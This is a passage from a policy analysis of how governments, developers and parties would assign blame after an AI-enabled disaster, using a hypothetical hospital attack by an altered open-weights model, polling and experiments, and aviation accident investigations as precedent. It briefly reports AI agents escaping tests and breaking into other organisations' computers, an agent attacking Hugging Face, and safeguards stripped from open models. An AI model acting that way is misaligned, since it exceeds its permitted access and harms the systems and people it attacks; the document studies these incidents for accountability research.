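The Chinese government might have been able to stop the release. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. American investigators could tell from Beijing's public policies that it favours open models, but they would need secret intelligence or Chinese cooperation to learn whether officials had discussed this model.

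Apart from the attackers, **whoever altered the model** took the most direct step towards making it dangerous. The platform that hosted the altered version could have removed it, and may have the uploader's email address and upload times. If the uploader used a false name and a borrowed connection, investigators might never identify them. Their motive might also be unclear, because researchers and hobbyists alter models too.

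**The cloud company** could have checked its customer's identity more carefully. It would not normally see what a customer asks a model running on rented machines, but it would have payment details, login addresses and whatever the group left on the disks. An American court could order it to hand them over.

**The extremist group** chose the target and started the attack. Its members may have left behind their instructions to the agent, as the Korean attacker did, and messages on their phones. Police could establish who ran the system once they find these records.

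**The hospitals** could have kept their software up to date, separated laboratory systems from office computers and practised working without either. Their own records would show how the agent got in.

Most of the evidence about the operator is in the United States, but much of the evidence about the developer and Beijing is in China. Investigators could therefore prove what the operator did and still be unable to disprove a claim that Beijing wanted the harm to happen. They would also learn where the model came from before they learned who was responsible, which would give the public time to confuse the two.

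### Whom each side would name

The following table is a forecast from each party's interests, not a record of what anyone has said about such an attack.

| Party | What it would probably stress | What it would rather not discuss |
|---|---|---|
| The president | A Chinese company built the model | The administration considered restrictions and chose not to impose them |
| The opposition | The president ignored warnings about Chinese AI | Its own record on rules for cloud companies |
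| Supporters of a ban | Beijing encourages these releases | A ban on official use would not have stopped the group |
| The cloud company | Criminals used a stolen identity | It rented them the computers |
| American developers of closed models | Nobody can recall published weights | Hackers also use closed American models |
| The hospitals | No hospital could resist an AI agent | Old software and poor backups |
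| Beijing | Americans attacked Americans from American computers | How easily somebody removed the developer's safeguards |

The president's position is weaker than it first appears, because blaming China invites the reply that the president knew about the models and let Americans keep using them. The opposition could make the same accusation against China without having to defend the administration's record.

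An accusation against a Chinese developer could also spread to the American companies that use its models. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) claimed that Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions to build on Chinese models threatened critical infrastructure. After a deadly attack, such companies would have a strong incentive to direct attention to the extremist group.

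### The case for and against blaming the developer

The best argument against the developer is that it released a model with a dangerous ability and couldn't take it back. TeamT5's chief analyst says DeepSeek has "very low cyber guardrails", which is one reason hackers like it. A company that knew its model could attack hospitals and released it anyway would share responsibility for the result, even if it didn't want anyone to be hurt.

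Critics can also argue that if Beijing promotes these releases for strategic gain, it should answer for the foreseeable harm. According to the chairmen, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investors help sustain developers that lose money. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accuses China in its title of trying to get American companies "addicted".

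Beijing might deserve criticism for a reckless policy of encouraging companies to publish models, but that is very different from ordering an attack. Under the rules of state responsibility, the extremists' conduct would count as China's only if they were acting for the Chinese state, for example under its instructions or control. Nothing in the scenario suggests they were.

In the developer's defence, the model is a general tool with far more harmless users than harmful ones. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate the July break-in. Less than three months later, the Korean attacker used GLM-5.3. In the hospital scenario, someone other than the developer had removed the safeguards, and American criminals ran the model on American machines. As with the anthrax strain, tracing the model to its source does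 not establish who used it.

The ease of removing safeguards complicates both arguments. The chairmen say that anyone can strip them from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If that is right, better safeguards would have stopped careless or poorly funded attackers but not a determined group. The developer would then find it much harder to defend publishing the weights at all than to defend not adding more safeguards. But the criticism of publishing the weights applies to every developer of a sufficiently capable open-weights model, including American ones.

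The developer's responsibility also depends on what the group would have used otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group had a 60 per cent chance of success with the Chinese model and a 50 per cent chance with the next best model it could download. The release then raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If the next best model had offered only a 10 per cent chance, the release raised it by 50 points. A developer whose model is far ahead of other open models therefore bears more responsibility. Its share shrinks as others catch up, which may take only months.

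### American models in foreign hands

American companies also publish weights, and NDTV lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam as examples. If a Brazilian group used an altered copy of Nemotron, running on a Brazilian cloud, to shut down hospitals in São Paulo, American officials would probably reply that Nvidia had released a general tool, that somebody else had altered it and that Brazilians had carried out the attack. Beijing would make the same arguments about the hospitals in the United States.

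Official encouragement doesn't clearly distinguish Chinese open models from American ones either. Members of Congress want to promote American open models, and the House chairmen's recommendations include building an American alternative to the Chinese ones. If promoting open models makes a government answerable for their misuse, the US government would be answerable for misuse of American models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

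A Chinese developer could still deserve harsher treatment if it had hidden a backdoor in the model, ignored specific warnings that other developers acted on, or taken orders from Chinese intelligence. The chairmen argue that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing, which would make such orders easier to suspect. Investigators could look into each of these claims, and an American company that did the same would deserve the same criticism.

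### When an American model helped to train the Chinese one

The chain of responsibility may also start in the United States, if the Chinese model was distilled from an American one. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but American companies complain that Chinese rivals have done it on a huge scale with models they had no permission to copy.

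On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made this accusation formally in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also repeated the July charge that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also said Z.ai had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning.

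The next day, China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, said that companies around the world commonly use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press, 2026). American companies have also distilled one another's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models.

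If the agencies are right, people could blame either China or the United States for a disaster involving such a model. An American politician could say that China had stolen an American capability and released it without proper safeguards. Part of this argument has support, since a teacher model's safeguards do not necessarily carry over to the student model, according to Just Security. A Chinese official could reply that, by Washington's own account, the dangerous capability was American.

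Each argument would be somewhat awkward for the side making it. Beijing would have to rely on an accusation it calls groundless, and American developers would have to explain why they had not stopped the copying. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Lawyers for the dead patients' families might ask when Anthropic first noticed the accounts.

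The advisory would not settle what caused the harm. To blame the American teacher model, investigators would have to show that the student learned the specific ability that did the damage from that model. For Moonshot, the agencies list software engineering, mathematics and training methods. Software engineering is relevant to hacking, but a model can learn it from many other sources, and Just Security acknowledges that outsiders find it hard to measure how much a given campaign contributed.

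Distillation could also mislead investigators. A model trained on another model's outputs may pick up that model's phrasing and habits, so investigators who had only the agent's messages might name the wrong developer. If they had the agent's weights, they could avoid this mistake by comparing them with those of published models.

By the same reasoning, if xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train the model that the attacker ran in Claude Code in the Korean case, OpenAI would share the blame for the attacks on Korean banks. Few people would accept this, and those who reject it need a reason for treating the companies behind Kimi or GLM differently. Unauthorised copying may support a claim of theft, but it does little to establish who is to blame for a later attack.

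### If the group had made a pathogen

If the same extremist group had instead used the model to help make a virus, attribution would probably be slower. The group could have spent months in a laboratory before anyone fell ill, and the virus may carry no sign of which model helped. Investigators might identify the model only after finding the group's computers, so the earliest accusations would be based on rumour.

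*Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises that tested how officials might respond to a disaster of this kind. The 119 participants included senior government officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

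The participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought the government would achieve more by restricting AI models or by concentrating on the people and states that might misuse them. They also depended on whether participants thought AI had transformed biological threats or merely made existing ones easier to carry out. Restricting models looks more worthwhile if a model gave an unskilled group an ability it could not otherwise have had. If the group already had trained biologists, the police and intelligence agencies should concentrate on finding people like them.

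After harm involving a Chinese open-weights model, restricting models would direct attention to Beijing, while pursuing the culprits would direct it to the domestic group. Restrictions could also cover American models, though, and the culprits could be foreign, since some dangerous actors in RAND's scenario were states. Still, a president who preferred a foreign culprit would have a reason to favour restrictions. They could not delete copies that people had already downloaded, but they might slow the spread of the next model.

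Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Like disconnecting vulnerable machines in the Los Angeles scenario, this would help no matter who was responsible. It would also let the government act while investigators were still working out whether the model had made much difference.

### If the hospitals were in China

Suppose instead that the hospitals are in Chengdu, the attackers and their cloud company are Chinese, and the altered model came from Nvidia. Chinese officials could truthfully say that an American model had been used in an attack on Chinese patients. American officials would answer that the attackers were Chinese criminals using Chinese computers. Each government would be making the arguments the other made in the first hospital case.

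If Beijing held Nvidia responsible for whatever strangers do with altered copies of its model, the same standard would make Alibaba answerable for more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. Beijing has promoted open models as a way to gain influence abroad, so it would probably prefer a narrower charge, such as a hidden backdoor or a link between Nvidia and American intelligence.

After deaths in Chengdu, Chinese officials would find it easier to blame a closed American model than a Chinese open-weights one. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue that closed models are not inherently safer than open ones and that countries need to cooperate on the risks. Officials could repeat the point about closed models and leave out the call for cooperation.

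If the model were hosted, its American developer would have records that Chinese investigators would need. But Chinese users often reach American models through resellers that hide the users' location and identity. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of such services, known as "transfer stations". The developer's logs might lead only to a reseller's account. If that reseller were in China, Chinese police could question its staff themselves, and less of any delay would be due to Washington refusing to help.

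## Who gains from blaming abroad, and under what conditions

Blaming foreigners is most useful to whoever the public would otherwise hold responsible. Polls and experiments on AI harm give some idea of who that would be, though most of them deal with small or fictional incidents.

### Whom people hold responsible for AI harm

After AI systems escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, YouGov asked Britons who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Fifty-six per cent chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14 per cent the individual researchers or engineers, 8 per cent the government or regulators, and 7 per cent the organisation that the AI had broken into.

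Specialists also hold developers responsible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 risks from AI. For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was "highly" or "primarily" responsible. Governance bodies received similarly high ratings.

YouGov's 8 per cent should give governments little reassurance, because respondents were asked only for the main culprit and the incidents had injured nobody. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. After a deadly failure, many voters would already be inclined to believe that officials had neglected their duty.

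Blame also depends on whether the user ordered the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 British and American participants about an AI system that chose to hack bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45, a standardised difference of 0.66, which researchers usually consider medium-sized. In a second experiment, about 55 people read a version in which the user had ordered the hacking. They gave the user 87 and the AI 47, a standardised difference of 0.96.

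Carro and Lagnado then tested two versions of the scenario on about 160 new participants. In one, the developer had ignored alarming test results, and in the other it had never run the tests. These participants blamed the user less than the earlier ones had, but rated the AI almost the same. They judged the developer about equally harshly in both versions, so a company may gain little from saying it didn't know about the danger.

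These results suggest that a leader who wants to blame foreigners would do best to blame a foreign person who gave the order. Blaming a foreign developer might also work, since participants considered the developer a major cause even when somebody else had ordered the crime, but the same tendency would hurt a domestic developer.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for fictional accidents, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the affected judgements, depending on the method of counting, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would therefore have its own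 reason to welcome a foreign culprit, since some of the blame might otherwise fall on the hospital.

None of these studies reports results for a foreign state as a possible culprit, and no known study directly tests foreign blame after an AI disaster. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of crisis.

### What leaders have gained by blaming outsiders

In *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?*, Abouharb, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave 1,946 Kenyans fictional newspaper articles about tax rises and spending cuts. A version saying that the International Monetary Fund had forced the government to act raised support for President William Ruto by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical respondent from the 50th percentile of support to about the 54th. When the article also reported that the opposition blamed the government, the effect fell by about half and was no longer statistically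 significant.

The article's effect on blame depended on how the researchers asked. It reduced the share blaming Ruto by 12 to 20 percentage points when respondents had to choose between him and the IMF. Respondents blamed the IMF more, and Ruto just as much as before, when they rated each separately. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a similar pattern in experiments on AI. People who saw an AI as having a humanlike mind blamed the company behind it less, but only when they had to divide the blame.

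A poll that asks people to choose between the president and China could therefore exaggerate how much the president gains from blaming China. In an election, voters choose between the president's party and its opponents, so they can blame China fully and still vote against the government. The Kenyan experiment was about austerity, though, and people may react differently to an alleged attack that has killed their neighbours.

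American evidence also suggests that leaders don't benefit from shifting blame. In survey experiments that compared accepting blame with deflecting it, Miller and Reeves (2022) found that deflecting blame either had no effect on an executive's standing or damaged it, even after accounting for partisanship and the severity of the crisis. In Porumbescu and colleagues' "Chinese virus" experiment, the multiple-choice answers showed a very small increase in blame for Chinese residents of the United States, so accusing a state can hurt people who have nothing to do with it.

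*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found, in an experiment with 2,025 Americans, that support for retaliation fell when the attribution of a cyberattack was less certain. The effect varied with the suspected country and the respondent's party. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* also found partisan division in how Americans judge such attributions, particularly over the threat from Russia. A leader's own supporters may accept an accusation on evidence that other voters consider too weak.

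### Gains and losses by party

The table compares the three situations for an American disaster. The entries are inferences from each party's interests.

| Party | What foreign blame brings | What it costs | Where it is most attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Attention moves from regulation to defence | Pressure to retaliate, and a humiliating retraction if the charge is false | Cyberattack of unknown origin |
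| Opposition | A chance to call the government weak | Less attention to the government's own failures | Foreign open-weights model |
| Responsible developer | It becomes a victim and may have a defence in court | Questions about its security, and disgrace if its logs contradict it | Failure of its own frontier system |
| Its domestic competitors | Less risk of strict rules for all, and perhaps protection from foreign rivals | A failed rival keeps customers they could have won | Foreign open-weights model |
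| Security agencies | Money, authority and a familiar mission | Exposure of secret sources, and questions about missed warnings | Cyberattack of unknown origin |
| Open-model companies and users | Attention moves from the model to the attacker | Suspicion of any foreign model they use | Cyberattack of unknown origin |
| Advocates of regulation | Support for controls on foreign models | Domestic rules look like a handicap in a contest with an enemy | Foreign open-weights model |
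| Accused government | Its public may rally behind it | Sanctions, lost customers and possibly war | Failure of the accuser's frontier system |

An incumbent president most needs someone abroad to blame when a domestic frontier AI system has failed, but the developer's logs may then disprove a false accusation. After a cyberattack of unknown origin, a foreign attacker is plausible from the start, and nobody yet knows which official decisions mattered. If a Chinese open-weights model is involved, the president can truthfully mention China but must explain why Americans were free to use the model.

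A Republican president's supporters might be more receptive to blaming a foreign country than Americans as a whole. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that slightly less than half of Americans consider it highly important for AI policy to help the country compete with China, and that Republicans are more likely to think so. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) describes a September poll of 1,277 adults in which 73 per cent put safe and responsible development first and 23 per cent put staying ahead of other countries first. Those answers predate any deadly incident, and fear of an enemy could change them.

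The opposition can blame both China and the president, but it cannot assume voters would trust it to do better, because few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. After the November 2026 elections, Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings. They would gain more from evidence of poor supervision than from accusing a foreign country, which would shift attention to the Pentagon.

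A developer can blame outsiders in two main ways. It can say that somebody stole or tampered with its system, which raises questions about its security, or that somebody misused the system, which does less damage to the product's reputation. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of already shifting responsibility for chatbot harms to users, though this is a commentator's reading and does not concern foreign users. A developer would struggle to persuade people, since 74 per cent of Americans in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, while 33 per cent worried more about the agents, so blaming a human attacker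 would at least match a common fear.

A failed company's competitors would normally prefer to say that it had cut corners. They have a reason to join it in blaming a foreign source only if the government is considering rules that would restrict them too. American companies that sell closed models could gain from blaming a Chinese open-weights model, since a ban on such models would remove cheap competition.

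Security agencies could be reluctant to blame a foreign attacker, because they would have to defend the attribution to allies and legislators who can ask for the evidence. If China had prepared the attack for months, people would also ask why American intelligence had missed it.

Whether advocates of regulation gain from blaming a foreign culprit depends on the regulation they want. A Chinese culprit helps those who want to ban Chinese models but hurts those who want a treaty with Beijing. Supporters of licensing in the United States lose if the public concludes that the danger comes from countries American law cannot reach. The Australian government, however, used OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal to support a domestic AI law. OpenAI was foreign, but it did business in Australia and could be made to follow Australian rules.

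### Predictions that could fail

The percentages below are judgements about how likely each prediction is to hold when its conditions apply.

| Party | Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | In the first week, leaders will name or hint at a foreign state more often after an attack of unknown origin than after a domestic system fails | 75% | Comparable cases or exercises show no difference, or the opposite |
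| Opposition | It will mainly attack the government's supervision, unless most of its own voters believe the foreign charge | 75% | It leads with the foreign charge although most of its voters doubt it |
| Responsible developer | After deaths, it will stress foreign theft, tampering or misuse, unless outsiders already have its logs | 55% | It accepts responsibility before outsiders have the logs |
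| Domestic competitors | They will blame the failed company's practices, unless new rules threaten the whole industry | 60% | They support a claim of foreign theft when no such rules are likely |
| Security agencies | In the first week, they will be less definite than politicians about which state is responsible | 70% | An agency names a state without qualification before any senior politician does |
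| Open-model companies and users | They will stress who ran the model, not where it came from | 85% | A company that relies on Chinese models calls for restrictions on them within a month |
| Advocates of regulation | They will demand the same laws as before the disaster | 85% | Leading groups change their main demand within a month |
| Accused government | It will deny the charge within two days and criticise the accuser's own AI | 85% | It stays silent, or offers its records without a counter-accusation |

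A broader prediction about developers, covering all harm, has already failed. OpenAI blamed nobody abroad when it admitted in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though outsiders did not yet have OpenAI's logs. Limiting the prediction to deaths removes this counterexample but leaves the prediction with no supporting case. Confidence in the narrower prediction is therefore only slightly better than even.

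One contrary case would not refute any of these predictions. If an 85 per cent prediction is correct, it should fail in three or more of five independent cases only about 3 per cent of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against it. The same result would be much weaker evidence against a 55 per cent prediction, which would fail that often about 41 per cent of the time even if it were correct. Rather than wait for real disasters, researchers could repeat exercises like RAND's with players as opposition leaders, company lawyers and reporters, and vary whether the logs survive.

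### How China's incentives differ

An American president can seldom choose whether the public hears about a disaster. Chinese leaders have more choice, because the Communist Party controls the main news organisations and censors can remove posts. If a Chinese frontier system failed and few people noticed, accusing the United States would draw attention to a failure the government might otherwise conceal. The gain from accusing now could therefore be negative in the decision model.

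Secrecy becomes less useful once hospitals have closed or the harm has spread abroad. Beijing would then need an explanation, and it could punish a company or local officials instead of accusing Washington. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) uses Chernobyl to warn about this kind of government, attributing the 1986 disaster to a flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes, made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling". Chernobyl supports the worry that officials will handle a disaster badly, but it offers little evidence about whether they will blame another country.

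Chinese leaders who falsely blamed the United States would have less to fear from being refuted at home. No opposition party could hold hearings, and Chinese newspapers would be unlikely to publish an American investigation that cleared the United States. But no rival candidate would be demanding that they name a culprit immediately. An American president would be more likely to be exposed but also under more pressure to speak, so it is hard to say which government would make a false accusation first.

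Chinese state media readily used the Hugging Face attack to promote the country's own models, but an accident in China would be harder to use this way. If officials said that an American model had disabled a hospital in Chengdu, patients' families could ask who had allowed the hospital to depend on it. They might also ask whether Chinese models were any safer, especially if their developers had trained them on the outputs of American ones.

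Loudly claiming that AI models carry hidden foreign dangers could also make customers in Brazil or Indonesia suspicious of Qwen as well as ChatGPT. Accusing American intelligence of ordering an attack would carry less of this risk but be far more dangerous if the charge were false. If state media encouraged public anger, the government could also find it hard to back down later.

### Would leaders avoid an expensive accusation?

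American leaders would have good reasons not to blame China. An accusation could provoke trade retaliation, ruin a summit and harm American companies that depend on Chinese models or customers. It could also damage the American AI industry more directly, by prolonging public discussion of dangerous AI. In the September poll, 55 per cent of Americans thought a slowdown in AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. A president who favours rapid development might therefore want that discussion to end, whoever was responsible for the catastrophe.

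Leaders also have a longer-term reason to find the real cause. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries that manage AI accidents well could eventually overtake rivals that developed advanced AI first. Wrongly blaming a foreign actor would leave the fault unrepaired, and it could cause another accident. But the benefits of repairing it would come over years, and some would go to the president's successors.

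Much of what governments did in 2026 supports the case for restraint. Taiwan and South Korea did not rush to blame China for the attacks on them, and Australia accused OpenAI but not the United States.

In September, three American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, despite the possible damage to trade. But the agencies had time to prepare the charge and were not responding to a disaster.

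The American and Australian accusations both named companies, which left the governments room to negotiate. This suggests, with 75 per cent confidence, that the first official accusation against a foreign party after an ambiguous AI catastrophe will name a company or a group of hackers rather than a government.

Deaths could weaken this restraint. None of the 2026 incidents killed anyone, so leaders risked little by staying silent. The White House remained cautious about Iraq even after the anthrax letters killed people, but after an AI disaster a president might have less risky options than war, such as sanctions on a Chinese developer.

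Blaming China for a disaster could also help President Trump argue against slowing AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times, he opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. After a disaster blamed on China, he could present faster development as part of America's defence. Blaming an American company would instead strengthen the case for the regulation he has resisted.

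A planned summit with China would give the president a reason to wait for evidence before assigning blame. But the opposition could then accuse him of protecting the summit, and an honest statement that nobody yet knew who was responsible might look like a favour to Beijing.

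## Aviation, where the investigators are named before the crash

A president can wait for evidence more easily if somebody already has the job of producing it by a known date. Civil aviation has had such an arrangement since 1951. When an airliner crashes abroad, governments do not have to negotiate who will investigate, because nearly all of them have accepted Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation.

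### What Annex 13 requires

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the rules for accident investigations. Under ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and any proceedings that do so must be separate. The annex also restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements outside the investigation, since people who fear prosecution may stop talking to investigators.

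The country where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the country where its operator is based, may each appoint a representative to take part. One country often has several of these roles, as in the three crashes discussed below.

| Role | Ethiopian Airlines 302 (2019) | MH17 (2014) | PS752 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
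| Country where it crashed | Ethiopia | Ukraine | Iran |
| Country of registration and operator | Ethiopia | Malaysia | Ukraine |
| Country of design and manufacture | United States | United States | United States |
| Country that led the investigation | Ethiopia | Netherlands | Iran |

Representatives may visit the site, examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, attend the reading of the flight recorders and join discussions of the causes. They may bring advisers from the manufacturer, so Boeing engineers can help investigate the crash of a Boeing aircraft. Representatives may not disclose findings without the consent of the country leading the investigation. A country involved only because its citizens died may send an expert to the site and receive facts cleared for release, but the expert takes no part in the analysis.

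The main deadlines are:

- **30 days** for a preliminary report to the other countries involved. The 2024 edition, which is later than all three crashes, recommends publishing a written preliminary report within the same period if the accident attracts unusual public attention.
- **30 days** for those countries to comment on the draft final report, or 60 if one of them asks for more time.
- **12 months**, "if possible", for the final report. If investigators miss this date, they must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash.

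If the leading country rejects a comment on the draft, the country that made it can have it appended to the final report, as long as it concerns a specific technical point. The leading country may also delegate all or part of the investigation to another country that agrees to take it on.

The country that leads the investigation under Annex 13 keeps that role even if its own forces or officials may have caused the crash. The annex contains no penalties, and governments may depart from many of its rules if they notify ICAO. They cannot opt out of investigating a fatal crash of a foreign aircraft, because the treaty itself requires it. Under the current text, other countries may ask to take over an investigation that the leading country has failed to start, but this gives them no right to enter its territory or collect the wreckage.

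### An American aircraft fails in Ethiopia

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one flown by Indonesia's Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. In both, false readings from a sensor led flight control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that Boeing had added MCAS to meet certification requirements, and that few people outside the company knew of it before the Lion Air crash.

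Of the three cases, this one is most like a frontier AI system failing in another country. A leading American company's software contributed to deaths abroad after an American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had approved the aircraft. The FAA at first defended the MAX, then grounded it on 13 March.

Nine days after the second crash, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transport committee, pointed to the pilots in an interview for AOPA's *'Why didn’t they … fly the airplane?'*. On 29 March, Graves and three other committee leaders, two of them Democrats, asked for a federal investigation of how other countries train their pilots. The request, described in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *T&I Leaders Call for Investigation of Training Provided to Foreign Pilots* (2019), included training for the MAX. It was reasonable after two crashes,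 but it also directed attention away from American certification.

Ethiopia published its preliminary findings on 4 April, 25 days after the crash. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, acknowledged the same day that false sensor data had activated MCAS in both crashes. After that, nobody could plausibly claim that the aircraft had worked properly.

The argument about the pilots continued. Gates reported in *Was pilot error a factor in the Boeing 737 Max crashes?* that Graves blamed both crews at a hearing in May and claimed that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. In his opening statement, reprinted in AJOT's *Statements from Hearing on Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, Graves complained that many people had already decided the FAA's processes were to blame. He based his case on both preliminary reports, so his critics could check it against the same documents.

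The AirInsight blog post *Blaming Pilots Isn't the Right Way Forward for Congress and the FAA* suggests that many of the congressmen took their argument from a report written for an investor with large holdings in Boeing. Ethiopian Airlines' chief executive, Tewolde GebreMariam, called Graves "seriously misinformed", according to *Ethiopian Airlines rejects 'pilot error' claim in US* (2019).

Some American pilots also defended the foreign crews. At another hearing, Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, said other crews who did not know about MCAS would probably not have acted very differently. The Eno Center for Transportation's *House Panel Lets Pilots, Airlines Discuss 737 MAX* quotes his testimony. This defence fits the Lion Air crew better than the Ethiopian one, because airlines received instructions about MCAS between the two crashes.

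The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* is dated 23 December 2022, more than 45 months after the crash. Its probable cause statement, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, concerns only MCAS and the false sensor readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board disagreed. It accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down but concluded that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

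NTSB (2022) describes how the dispute became public. The American board commented on Ethiopia's first draft in 2021, found the revised draft inadequate and sent longer comments. Ethiopia's final report neither adopted nor appended these comments, and linked only to an outdated version of them. The board took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself on 27 December 2022, the day it received the report, and published more in January (NTSB, 2023).

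The French investigation agency, BEA, also thought the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance. It too had asked Ethiopia to append its comments, according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*. Both the French and American agencies thought a bird had damaged the sensor, whereas Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault.

Ethiopia and the United States both had something to protect. The Ethiopian bureau was part of the transport ministry, and the government owned the airline. The American government had certified the aircraft. The American objections are harder to dismiss as a defence of Boeing because the French agency supported them, and France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, accused Ethiopia of trying to hide failings by the crew and the airline, though he fully accepted Boeing's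 responsibility. Javier de Luis, whose sister died in the crash, feared that the dispute would make people doubt the primary cause of both accidents.

The advance agreement gave American investigators access to evidence in Ethiopia, and the public had an account of the basic facts within a month. The agreement also let a French laboratory read the recorders, which made the work somewhat independent of the manufacturer's home country. But the final report came about two years after the end of the grounding, which lasted 20 months according to Flightradar24. The investigation also had no power to punish anyone, and American prosecutors settled separately with Boeing for more than $2.5 billion in January 2021.

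The claim that the pilots alone had caused the crashes was likely to be credibly refuted, but the weaker claim that they had contributed was unlikely to be, and American and French investigators later supported it. A politician could move from the first claim to the second without admitting an error.

### MH17 and the separate criminal inquiry

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting government forces. All 298 people on board died, most of them Dutch. Reuters' *Russian-built missile shot down MH-17* reports that many Western governments and experts immediately blamed the separatists. Four days later, Russia's defence ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter jet had been close to the airliner.

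Under Annex 13, Ukraine was supposed to lead the investigation of the MH17 crash, although it was one of the suspects and had left the airspace open. It delegated the work to the Dutch Safety Board. The Board's *Crash MH17, 17 July 2014* describes a memorandum of understanding between the two governments and a further agreement between their investigation agencies.

Delegating the investigation did not make the crash site, which the separatists controlled, safe to visit. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe notes that on 21 July the United Nations Security Council unanimously urged all states to cooperate in establishing accountability. The separatists handed the flight recorders to Malaysian officials, and a British laboratory read them. But Dutch investigators could not begin recovering the wreckage until November.

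The Dutch Safety Board published its final report in October 2015, almost 15 months after the crash. It concluded that the warhead of a Russian-made Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft. It also found that no military aircraft had been nearby, which contradicted the fighter jet story. Interfax-Ukraine's *No military aircraft flying above eastern Ukraine at same time as MH17* reports that this finding drew on both Ukrainian and Russian radar data, which showed three other airliners, the closest 33 kilometres away.

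Investigators narrowed the launch site to 320 square kilometres. BBC News' *MH17 report* notes that finding the exact place was outside the board's remit. The board also concluded that Ukraine should have closed its airspace, because about 16 military aircraft had been brought down in the weeks before. The board seriously criticised Ukraine even though Ukraine had chosen the investigators, which gives outsiders some reason to trust the board's other findings.

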